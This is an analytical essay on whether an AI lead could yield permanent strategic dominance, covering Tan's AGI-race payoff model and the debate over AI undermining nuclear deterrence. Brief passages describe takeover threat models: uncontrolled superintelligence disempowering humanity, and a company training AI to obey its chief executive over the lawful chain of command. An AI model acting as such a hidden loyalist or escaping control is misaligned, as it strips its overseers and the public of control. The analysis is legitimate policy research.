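The United States lost its advantage over the Soviet Union because the Soviets kept building bombers and missiles until enough of them could survive an attack. People who expect an unlimited interval in AI think the leader could prevent its rival from catching up as the Soviets did. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its holders expect AI systems to take over most of the work of improving AI, turning a small lead into a large one. The leader would then use its AI to design weapons and defences good enough to disarm every rival with little loss to itself. It would shut down the rivals' AI programmes, by threats or by force, and its dominance would become permanent.

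The doctrine assumes that the leader can control its own AI. People who doubt this but accept the rest of the argument expect superintelligence to wipe out or permanently disempower humanity, whoever builds it. Amadori and colleagues add that a state that won the race might not remain stable at home, and its interval would presumably end if it collapsed.

### A lead that widens

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who is known for her forecasts of AI progress, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She argues that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of the same few months will mean a much larger gap in ability.

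Suppose that the follower goes through the same stages as the leader, three months later. If the ability of AI doubles every year, by whatever measure, the leader's system is always about 19 per cent better. If it doubles every month, the leader's system is always eight times as good. In both cases, the follower will match the leader's present system in three months. Faster progress increases the gap in ability without lengthening the delay. To lengthen the delay, the leader would have to hinder the follower or improve faster than the follower will at the same stage, perhaps because it has more computing power. The claim that the interval has no end therefore depends mainly on the last part of the doctrine, in which the leader stops its rivals.

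Some companies have also forecast a lasting lead. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. The forecast allowed for several companies to share the lead, and in June 2026 Cotra still described the top companies as very close to one another.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, an essay published by the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2019) thinks one project could gain such an advantage even in a soft takeoff, a gradual rise from human-level AI to something far beyond it, because a superintelligence might out-innovate the rest of the world combined. The usual objection is that technology rarely jumps. Objectors expect AI to spread as the Industrial Revolution did, through trade and theft among many competitors,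 and coalitions to form against whoever is in front. Kokotajlo grants that no single nation got far enough ahead during the Industrial Revolution, because there were always a few at the leading edge to keep each other in check.

### How much advantage is decisive?

Bostrom counts a strategic advantage as decisive only if it is enough for "complete world domination". In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group post, readers of his book applied this standard to history. One suggested that the United States had such an advantage just after 1945, if it had been willing to bomb Soviet cities and keep making more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from far greater losses in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. The Harmon committee's 1949 estimates support the reply.

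In the same discussion, one reader argued that an AI project would not need to outproduce the rest of the world, only to overcome a well-chosen part of it, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this depended on scale, because a project with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else, but without such a change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. His point about scale matters less for a race between the United States and China, because each starts with a large share of the world's wealth and weapons.

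Other writers use a lower standard. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* says a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage. This is close to an open monopolist interval against every nuclear power at once, and it might last only a week. A companion essay, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, suggests asking how long someone would need to control a superintelligence to complete a proposed route to dominance. A rogue employee might have control for a few hours, and a military coup for a few days. Neither could complete a route that takes three years, but a government might.

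### Would a lead of months be enough?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the best-known argument for military dominance in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. His main example, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, is the Gulf War of 1991. By his estimate, the American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology and little or no advantage in numbers. It beat the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

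Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then be worth as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. The arithmetic is roughly right, because at ten times the usual pace, a two-year lead equals twenty years of ordinary progress. But a three-month lead equals only two and a half years. For three months to match the coalition's lead, military technology would have to advance about a hundred times faster than usual.

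Aschenbrenner reaches "mere months" with a different argument. If AI improves itself very quickly, a few months could separate systems at about human level from systems well beyond it. The first of these more advanced systems might be decisive before anyone had deployed them widely. He suggests that they could shut down older armed forces by hacking, threaten every enemy leader with small drone swarms, or design new biological weapons. He calls this plausible, not certain, and conditional on a rapid intelligence explosion.

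Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would probably hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles in their bases, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. The Gulf War can't support this claim because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In his other example, Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of about 300 missiles. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear missiles would still reach their targets.

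Defending against missiles has also cost more than building them. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. A country with better AI might reverse this by automating most of the work of designing its defences. In the example, the price of interceptors would have to fall by more than 90% while the price of missiles stayed the same. A follower with slightly older AI could probably make its missiles cheaper too, so the leader would need both good AI and a large lead over the follower.

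Aschenbrenner writes that being months behind on AGI could mean "being permanently left behind". He also warns that China could easily steal the key algorithms from American laboratories, or even a finished AGI, and then start its own intelligence explosion. Such a theft could end the lead, so his two claims are consistent only if the leader protects its systems until it has turned them into weapons. He urges American laboratories to start protecting theirs at once. He admits that unknown scientific limits and practical obstacles could slow the whole process.

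### A company as the leader

Cotra applies the argument to a private company, which has no army. A company that is a few months ahead at about the time AI matches human AI researchers might quickly develop AI far more powerful than any competitor's. She thinks there is a good chance of this, but says it depends heavily on the speed of takeoff.

The company could then gain power in two ways. It could sell its AI to the government, and the police and armed forces might come to depend on it completely because no other system could defend them against AI of that quality. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive instead of the lawful chain of command, the state would be relying on systems that Cotra compares to foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons, which Cotra thinks could plausibly pose a real threat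 to the American military.

If a state depended on a company's software to run its forces, the company could gain an interval without attacking the state's weapons. The state would still have its missiles and submarines, but R(t), the damage it could do in reply, would be low because the company's software controlled them. Countries that bought a rival's AI for their armed forces might be exposed in the same way, though a nuclear power would have obvious reasons not to do that.

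A company is also easier to stop than a foreign state, since its staff and data centres are usually within reach of the police. Christiano argued in 2014 that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm start taking theirs. A reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than her scenario. Cotra's proposals would also make that scenario less likely. She wants the law to require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outside inspectors would have to check that companies did both. The sales rule would leave the leading company with almost no advantage over its customers.

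### Tan's model

Tan treats the race as a choice between deploying AGI first and letting the rival do so. He uses five quantities:

- V is the value of the prize, meaning everything that AGI would bring if it worked as intended.
- I is what the leader pays to deploy it.
- D is the harm that each side would suffer if the AGI escaped control and caused a global catastrophe.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe. It rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly.
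- S is the follower's share of the prize.

The leader's expected payoff is

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower's is

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

Both sides suffer the catastrophe, whoever caused it, so the term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs. A state would rather lead than follow if L is greater than F. The catastrophe term cancels when the two are compared, which leaves (1 − 2S)πV > I. The preemption threshold, the prize at which a state would rather go first than second, is therefore

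V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D is nowhere in this formula. But a state that simply asked whether deployment was worth the risk would want L to be greater than zero. That gives the survival threshold:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan's "suicide region" lies between the two thresholds. Suppose I = 1, S = 0 and π = 0.8, so the follower gets nothing and the AGI has a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe. The preemption threshold is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If D is 10, the survival threshold is (1 + 0.2 × 10) / 0.8 = 3.75. With a prize worth 2, the state that deploys first can expect to lose 1.4, and the state that lets its rival go first can expect to lose 2. Each state would therefore rather deploy first, even though it expects to end up worse off than if neither had deployed.

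In the Lowy Institute article, Tan compares AGI to a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding. No firm would build such a product for an ordinary market, but a state might if the alternative were defeat.

If D rises to 100, the survival threshold rises to 26.25 and the preemption threshold stays at 1.25. The width of the suicide region, which is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, grows from 2.5 to 25. The May 2026 version of the paper reverses the subtraction, which would make the width negative and cause it to decrease as D grows. This is an algebra slip, but Tan's conclusion that a worse catastrophe widens the region is correct on his assumptions.

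A state may also believe that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. The catastrophe terms then no longer cancel, and the fear of catastrophe makes the state hurry. Suppose a government gives its own AGI a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's a 0.7 chance. With D at 10 and S at 0, its preemption threshold under Tan's formula is zero, so it would deploy first for any prize. If both governments believe their own AGI is safer, at most one can be right, but both will hurry.

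### The same formula with nuclear weapons

For comparison, Tan applies his reasoning to a nuclear first strike. Here π is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can fire, and D is the damage done by retaliation if the strike fails. A state that waits keeps the peace and gets zero. The strike is worthwhile only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero, so the nuclear threshold is

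V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If the chance of disarming the rival is one in ten and the damage from a failed strike, D, is 10, the prize has to be worth (1 + 9) / 0.1 = 100, or ten times that damage, before a strike makes sense.

| Threshold | π | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption, AGI | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Survival, AGI | 0.8 | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| First strike, nuclear | 0.1 | 100 | 910 |

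When the interval is near zero, π is close to zero, and the threshold is so high that no realistic prize could justify a strike. When π is close to 1, the threshold falls almost to I, the cost of the strike itself, and the size of D hardly matters. So the nuclear formula covers both a rival that can retaliate and one that can't. It does not imply that nuclear weapons are stabilising in themselves, which fits the history of the 1950s.

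If S is 0 and π is the same, the nuclear threshold equals the AGI survival threshold. Both are 3.75 at π = 0.8 and D = 10. The lower threshold for preemption comes entirely from Tan's assumption that a nuclear power is safe if it waits, while a state that waits in the AI race is exposed to whatever its rival's AGI does.

Tan also gives π a different meaning in each case. In the AGI race it is the chance that the AGI is safe, and the model has no separate term for the chance that a safe AGI could disarm the other side. By setting S near zero, he in effect makes that chance 1. But a state with a safe AGI would still have to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed rival, and the nuclear formula would apply to that decision. If AGI raised the chance of disarming the rival from 0.1 to 0.5, the threshold with D at 10 would fall from 100 to 12. If the chance rose to 0.9, the threshold would be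 about 2.2 with D at 10, but still about 12 with D at 100. AGI could therefore make an attack much more tempting and still leave the attacker with a serious risk of retaliation.

### The unlimited interval is an assumption

Tan's equations don't include the length of the interval directly, but it affects S, the follower's share. Tan expects S to be close to zero because AGI would dominate every field from research to warfare, and he cites Bostrom for this. Later, when he contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, he treats the leader's absolute domination as established, though he has argued for it only in a sentence or two. If it were false, the only change to the paper's calculations would be a larger S.

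A larger S weakens the pressure to race. Tan works out how large it must be to close the suicide region:

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the worked example this is 0.4 when D is 10 and about 0.49 when D is 100. If the two sides split the prize equally, S is 0.5 and neither has any reason to go first. Tan proposes a treaty under which the winner would share its gains.

A short interval would have a similar effect without a treaty. Suppose the prize is a steady income, which the leader takes in full during the interval and the two sides share equally afterwards. If both discount future income at 5 per cent a year, the follower's share of the prize after an interval of T years is S = 0.5e^(−0.05T). That is about 18 per cent for an interval of 20 years and nothing for an endless one. The suicide region disappears if the interval is shorter than about four and a half years when D is 10, or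 about six months when D is 100.

These figures depend on the discount rate and on the follower recovering completely, which it might never do if the leader used the interval to entrench itself. They also support Tan in one respect, because they show that a dangerous race doesn't require a near-infinite interval. If the catastrophe were bad enough, a year would be enough. But then the race is not evidence that the interval is near infinite. Governments might race just as hard for a few years of dominance, or for endless dominance that they wrongly believed they could achieve.

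### Whether the rival deploys anyway

The catastrophe term cancels because the follower's payoff is what a state gets after its rival has deployed AGI. If neither side deploys, there is no AGI catastrophe and both get zero. A state that isn't sure what its rival will do has to weigh both possibilities. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if this state waits. With S at 0, waiting then has an expected payoff of −q(1 − π)D, and the state should deploy only if the prize exceeds

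V = (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π

When q is 1, this is Tan's preemption threshold, and when q is 0, it is the survival threshold. In the example with D at 100, the threshold is 1.25 for a state that is certain its rival will deploy, 3.75 for one that thinks the chance is 90 per cent, and 13.75 for one that thinks it is 50 per cent. Even a small doubt about whether the rival will deploy brings back the deterrent effect of the catastrophe, and the effect is stronger for worse catastrophes.

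Tan's view that "warning shots" would not slow the race depends on the same certainty. He means limited AI disasters, such as an automated trading system crashing the markets. Such a disaster might convince both governments that D is higher than they thought, but he argues that they would keep racing because D cancels. That is right if q stays at 1. If the disaster also made each government more confident that the other would hold back, q would fall and both thresholds for deployment would rise.

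In this part of the race, with a prize worth 2 and D at 10, a state gets −1.4 by deploying first, −2 if its rival deploys first and 0 if neither does. It would rather wait as long as it trusts its rival to wait too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would do better by defecting whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* and call the race a trust dilemma. They accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. From these assumptions they argue that racing would increase the risks of great-power war, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy, so cooperation is the better strategy for both sides.

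The opposite view is common outside academic papers. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, quotes one writer who says of the AI race, "There's no mutually assured destruction. They win and you lose." The essay disputes that this makes racing the best choice whatever the other side does.

### When restraint is stable

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when two countries could both hold back. In their model, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the extra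 danger.

When both hold back, each can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Holding back is therefore the better choice, as long as the other side does the same, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

Suppose A is 10, B is 0 and x is 0.3, so the left side is 2. If c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, a country gets 5 when both hold back but only 4 if it accelerates alone, so neither has a reason to do so. Because B is 0, the loser gets nothing, as in Tan's winner-takes-all race. An unlimited interval makes restraint harder to sustain because it widens the gap between A and B, but a large enough shared danger can still outweigh this effect.

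Tan's cancellation also occurs in this model. If one country is already accelerating, the danger, c, falls on both sides whatever the other does. With c at 3, the other country gets 2 by joining in and 0 by holding back. A larger c lowers both payoffs equally, so joining in remains better. Mutual acceleration is therefore also stable, and two countries that began by racing could go on racing even though both would prefer to stop together.

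Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the income from ordinary AI in the meantime matters more, and each country can punish the other for accelerating. Restraint can then last if both earn more in the meantime by holding back together than by racing together. It becomes harder to sustain once both think AGI is close, because they have less income left to protect and less time to punish each other. Abraham and colleagues list several simplifications, including that both governments see the same risks and that AGI is certain to arrive. Their model also gives the baseline pace no risk of catastrophe, which makes restraint look safer than it may be.

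Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the time before a race, when the players can still choose whether to cooperate. In his own model, the race is under way and the rival accelerates by default. Their equations support his conclusion on that premise, but he has assumed the answer to their question. The catastrophe in Tan's model comes from deployment, not research, and two states may both be building AGI as fast as they can without being certain that the other will deploy an unsafe one. A race already under way is a reason to set q high, but setting it at exactly 1 would require each government to think that nothing it did could make the other wait.

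Two models from 2026 relax other assumptions. In Tan's main model, both sides have the same π at any given moment, and it improves only with time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, so the chance of disaster depends on how they compete. In this model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. This resembles Tan's suicide region, but not every race falls into it. Splitting the same resources among more firms makes development faster and AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

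In Root's model, the United States and China can sabotage each other as well as build or wait, and in some versions either can also strike first. A follower with these options doesn't have to accept a share of zero. In the simplest version, both sides end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Adding the wonder weapons and the option of striking first makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or its spread to other countries.

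## The case that nuclear retaliation would keep the interval near zero

Tan can give the follower almost nothing only if the leader's AGI could disarm a rival that already has nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think it probably could not. They argued this in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and at greater length in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. The political scientist James Fearon is more confident still in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the opposing case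 in AI Frontiers and in a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*

A leader that wanted impunity would have to destroy the rival's weapons before they could be launched, cut them off from the people who give the orders, or shoot down those that were launched. Even in combination, these methods would have to stop nearly every weapon within minutes or hours, in an operation nobody had rehearsed. If they failed, the leader would lose cities. The rival could make every part of the task harder, often without advanced AI.

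### Strength and resolve

Before 1945 a state's safety from invasion depended on its army, its economy and its allies. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that this changed because a state can use nuclear weapons on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. This is why much richer countries cannot safely invade North Korea, and they still could not if an AI boom made them even richer.

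Winter-Levy says that the "balance of nerves" decides contests between nuclear powers more than the balance of power does. Fearon compares such a crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose that a government standing firm gains v if the other side gives way and loses C if nuclear war follows, and that backing down is worth zero. It should stand firm only while the chance of war is below

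v / (v + C)

A leader that wants some of its rival's territory might value winning (v) at 20 and put the harm from nuclear war (C) at 100. It would then accept a risk of war of up to 17 per cent. A rival defending its own capital might put both at 100 and accept up to 50 per cent, so the leader would give way first, even if it were much richer.

AI could still change the result by changing C. If the leader could destroy enough of the rival's arsenal to cut its expected loss from 100 to 20, it too would accept a risk of 50 per cent. A leader could therefore take much greater risks in a crisis well before it could act with impunity. The argument from resolve thus depends on how many of the rival's weapons would survive.

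### Two survivors in two hundred

Suppose the rival has 200 weapons and the leader can destroy each one with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. On average, 200 × 0.01 = 2 weapons survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the leader would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent per weapon.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average survivors from 20 | Chance that none of 20 survives | Average survivors from 200 | Chance that none of 200 survives |
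|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 12% | 20 | Practically nil |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% | 2 | 13% |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.2 | 82% |

A small nuclear arsenal is far more vulnerable than a large one, so a side with an AI lead might be able to act with impunity against North Korea years before it could do so against Russia, if it ever could.

In practice the failures would not be independent. For example, all the missiles on one submarine survive or sink together, and a single warning could allow a whole missile force to launch. Suppose the leader's method destroys all 200 weapons 99 times in 100 and otherwise destroys none, perhaps because the rival has found out about it. Each weapon still has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, and the average number of survivors is still 2, but the chance that none survives is now 99 per cent. An attacker that knew only the success rate against each weapon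 could not tell how likely it was to destroy them all.

The attacker also could not easily check the 0.99 figure. It would need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon works at least 99 per cent of the time. An air force can fire missiles at a mock silo, but it cannot practise the whole attack, and only the whole attack would show which failures occur together. Fearon thinks better simulations would not solve this problem, because they would rest on assumptions that nobody could test. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have found every Chinese weapon and risk American cities on the result.

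The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, and that AI systems can appear confident when they are wrong. Doubt about whether the interval exists would not deter a president who wrongly believed in it, and he or she might act on that belief.

Specialists and governments have long disagreed about whether two surviving warheads are too many for an attacker to accept. Most academic specialists, according to Winter-Levy, think that even a few would make victory meaningless. American governments have long preferred "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty and that forces able to reduce the losses that much are worth having. The two schools disagree about U, the least damage an attacker would find unacceptable. In the example, 13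 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the chance of impunity if U is low enough, but the chance rises to about 98 per cent for a government that could bear the loss of five warheads' worth of targets.

### Submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are hard to find because they can be almost anywhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Navies have to listen for them, and only low-frequency sound carries far. Modern boats are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater, as Winter-Levy points out. AI might pick out faint traces by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which can sometimes show a submarine's wake on the surface. Pimpale would add satellite-mounted lasers. He accepts that satellites would detect a boat only occasionally, and that following it continuously would take underwater drones, which still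 struggle to operate on their own.

Covering even part of an ocean would take a huge number of drones, some of them in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its own submarines near its coast. Fearon repeats a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to stay reliable for at least another twenty years.

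The small number of missile submarines at sea may be a bigger weakness than their noise. Most navies keep only a fraction of theirs on patrol in peacetime, so a surprise attacker might have to find just a handful. A worried government could send out more of its existing submarines within weeks or months, while building quieter ones would take years.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. The crews hide them in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting, and move them at night or under cloud. AI would probably help an attacker most in finding these trucks. American satellites and other sensors already collect more data than analysts can examine, and machine learning is good at picking out a known type of vehicle from a large set of images. Winter-Levy notes that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training. If AI narrowed the area where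 a launcher could be, the attacker would need fewer warheads to cover it.

Mobile launchers can be protected from tracking with inexpensive countermeasures. If a country with 100 launchers builds 300 convincing decoys, the attacker has to track and perhaps strike 400 vehicles. The defender can also roof over stretches of road and move its launchers more often. In a crisis, it could attack the satellites tracking them, though that might start a war. This assumes the launchers are out of their garrisons, but *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* says Russia and China keep theirs in garrison during peacetime. Against a strike without warning, decoys in the forest would be little help unless some real launchers were out there too.

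Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose 2023 book examines AI and nuclear war, argues that combining data from so many different sensors may be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer could do it in a useful time. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far, and he is right to be cautious, because proofs of intractability usually concern the hardest versions of a problem, while an attacker needs a good answer for only one arsenal on one day. Geist's other argument is easier to accept. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises it as saying that AI could be a "fog of war machine", because it would also improve deception.

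### Silos and command systems

An attacker usually knows where the silos are. Hardening has protected them less and less as missiles have become more accurate, and AI might improve accuracy a little further. The silos' main protection now is their number and the chance that their missiles will launch before an attack arrives. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* recounts Lieber and Press's scenario for an attack on Russia in 2006, which needed 2,890 warheads for 799 aim points. The essay also cites Pentagon estimates that China went from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to 600 in 2025 and may have 1,000 by 2030.

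A state that plans to launch on warning will fire when its sensors detect an attack, before the first explosion. A land-based missile would give it half an hour's notice, and missiles fired from a nearby submarine would give it much less. AI might help an attacker delay or confuse the warning, and the defender might then lose its silos while its leaders were still deciding whether to launch. But an attacker could not count on this. If the rival had a one in ten chance of launching in time, the chance of impunity could not exceed 90 per cent, however good the attacker's weapons were.

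Russia said in 2024 that it might use nuclear weapons if it received reliable information about a massive air and space attack crossing its border. A Chinese military text allows for launching before enemy warheads arrive. American policy also permits this, although an official said in 1997 that the United States would wait for detonations.

Command networks connect warning sensors to political leaders and leaders to weapons. The American network consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres down, which AI would not make any easier to destroy. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks, and the hardest to assess. An attacker would need access to some of the best-protected computers in the world, perhaps for months. It could not test its malware on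 the real network, and a rival that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

Fearon adds that the effect of cutting communications would be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival's engineers restored the links. The rival could also separate its nuclear computers more strictly from other networks and give its forces codes on paper.

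Events since the interview may have changed this part of the debate more than any other. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, dates it to 24 November 2025. By June 2026 Pimpale could point to Anthropic's Mythos, an AI model that is good at finding software flaws. He still thought it unlikely that anyone could simply hack a launch-on-warning system, but he expected such flaws to let an attacker delay it or reduce the defender's confidence in it.

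Silencing the leadership may not prevent retaliation. A British submarine commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens a letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to fire back. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same purpose. Winter-Levy says its designers meant it to retaliate automatically. Pimpale's longer essay says it only passed the authority to launch to officers in a bunker, and quotes a retired Soviet general as saying that planners had rejected full automation as too dangerous. On either account, an attacker that killed the Soviet leaders would still have faced retaliation.

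### Missile defence

If the defender's weapons survive and its officers can fire them, the attacker can only try to shoot the missiles down. An intercontinental missile travels at about twenty times the speed of sound. The United States has 44 interceptors for such missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If it fired four at each warhead, and each hit or missed independently, it would have a 96 per cent chance of stopping any one warhead, but it would run out of interceptors after eleven warheads. Winter-Levy mentions American discussion of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

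Even a modest missile defence would help a state much more if it struck first. In the example of 200 weapons, if the leader could also stop nine in ten of those that survived the strike, its chance of complete success would rise from 13 to 82 per cent. Pimpale therefore regards missile defence as what makes the scheme viable.

AI could help missile defence by predicting a missile's path, making interceptors lighter and distinguishing warheads from decoys. But it would need data on real decoys to learn the difference, and the rival could hide them or alter its missile tests to mislead anyone watching. The rival could also use missiles that manoeuvre or come from unexpected directions, or send so many that the defence ran out of interceptors. If it could not get missiles through, it could deliver nuclear weapons another way. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo,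 partly because it worried about American missile defence. Fearon thinks a state facing a near-perfect shield would try to smuggle nuclear weapons into the leader's territory in advance.

### Pimpale's case: cheap engineering

Pimpale doesn't dispute most of these difficulties, but he thinks they come more from cost than from physical limits. In his view, an attacker could meet every requirement with known technology if it could afford enough satellites, drones and interceptors. He expects AI-assisted engineering to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leader would not need a superintelligence. In his longer essay, AI has automated most programming and routine office work, and human engineers do the rest.

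His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. With his $1 million missile and $10 million interceptor, the ratio is ten to one against the defence, and the rival can defeat the shield just by building more missiles. If the interceptor cost $100,000 instead, the rival would spend ten times as much on each extra missile as the leader would spend to stop it.

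These are round numbers for illustration, but they don't match the forecast. Cutting the interceptor's cost from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction, whereas a tenfold reduction would only make it cost the same as the missile.

The example also assumes that one interceptor always stops one missile. With today's 55 per cent success rate, the leader would need six interceptors for a 99 per cent chance of stopping one warhead. At $100,000 each, they would cost $600,000, still less than the missile. But if the missile also released ten decoys that looked like warheads, the leader would need 66 interceptors, which would cost $6.6 million. AI that improved accuracy or exposed the decoys would help as much as AI that cut the price.

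Most orbiting interceptors would also be over the wrong part of the world at any given moment, which is partly why Pimpale envisages about 100,000 of them in the longer essay. They would cost $10 billion in total at $100,000 each, which either superpower could easily afford, but $1 trillion at $10 million each.

Pimpale uses the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as evidence that AI could bring prices down that far. The companies spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, which he describes as mostly engineers' pay and analysis, and 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of what they sell, including technicians, materials, parts and launches.

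If AI made all the research, administration and selling free, the companies would still bear 31 to 51 per cent of their present costs, so their products would cost about a third to a half as much as they do now. To bring that down to a tenth, AI would also have to cut direct costs by 68 to 80 per cent. Pimpale's partial answer is that some direct costs are for white-collar work too, and that the price of a bought-in part includes its maker's engineering. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. But star trackers are expensive largely because manufacturers make so few of them, and large orders would bring the price down with or without AI.

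Both companies have also been developing new rockets, which increases the research share. A manufacturer of 100,000 identical interceptors would spread the design cost over all of them, so most of the price would come from materials, factories, assembly and launch. AI that only did office work would reduce these costs least, and Pimpale's forecast does not depend on better robots.

His other evidence is a 2021 index by Edward Felten and colleagues, which puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI. AI's abilities therefore overlap more with aerospace work than with work in most other industries. The index doesn't measure how much cheaper the products would become. Real estate scores about the same, and few people expect AI to make houses cost a tenth as much.

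Pimpale may still be right about the direction of change. Even a threefold cut in the cost of satellites would make mobile launchers easier to track, and the defender might have to spend heavily to keep up. But the evidence supports a cut of that size much better than the hundredfold cut in his example.

### From design to fielded system

A design also has to become a working force, which Fearon says requires factories, production processes, thousands of small decisions, and then soldiers or robots that have practised with the new equipment. Pimpale makes a similar point about research in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a task that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole task can get. If thinking takes six years of a ten-year weapons programme and tests take the other four, an infinitely fast AI still needs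 four years. He estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to break out. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, though he thinks it could grow as AI speeds up AI research.

Thousands of new satellites and interceptors would be impossible to hide during those years, and their purpose would be hard to disguise for long. By contrast, Winter-Levy points out that better software for analysing existing intelligence could be almost invisible. A leader might suddenly be able to find most of a rival's launchers without the rival knowing that anything had changed. He accepts that dangerous windows could open in this way, above all if AI advanced from below human level to far above it in weeks or months. But software alone would not sink submarines or stop missiles. The leader would have to attack with the forces it already had, before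 it could build the shield meant to intercept any surviving missiles.

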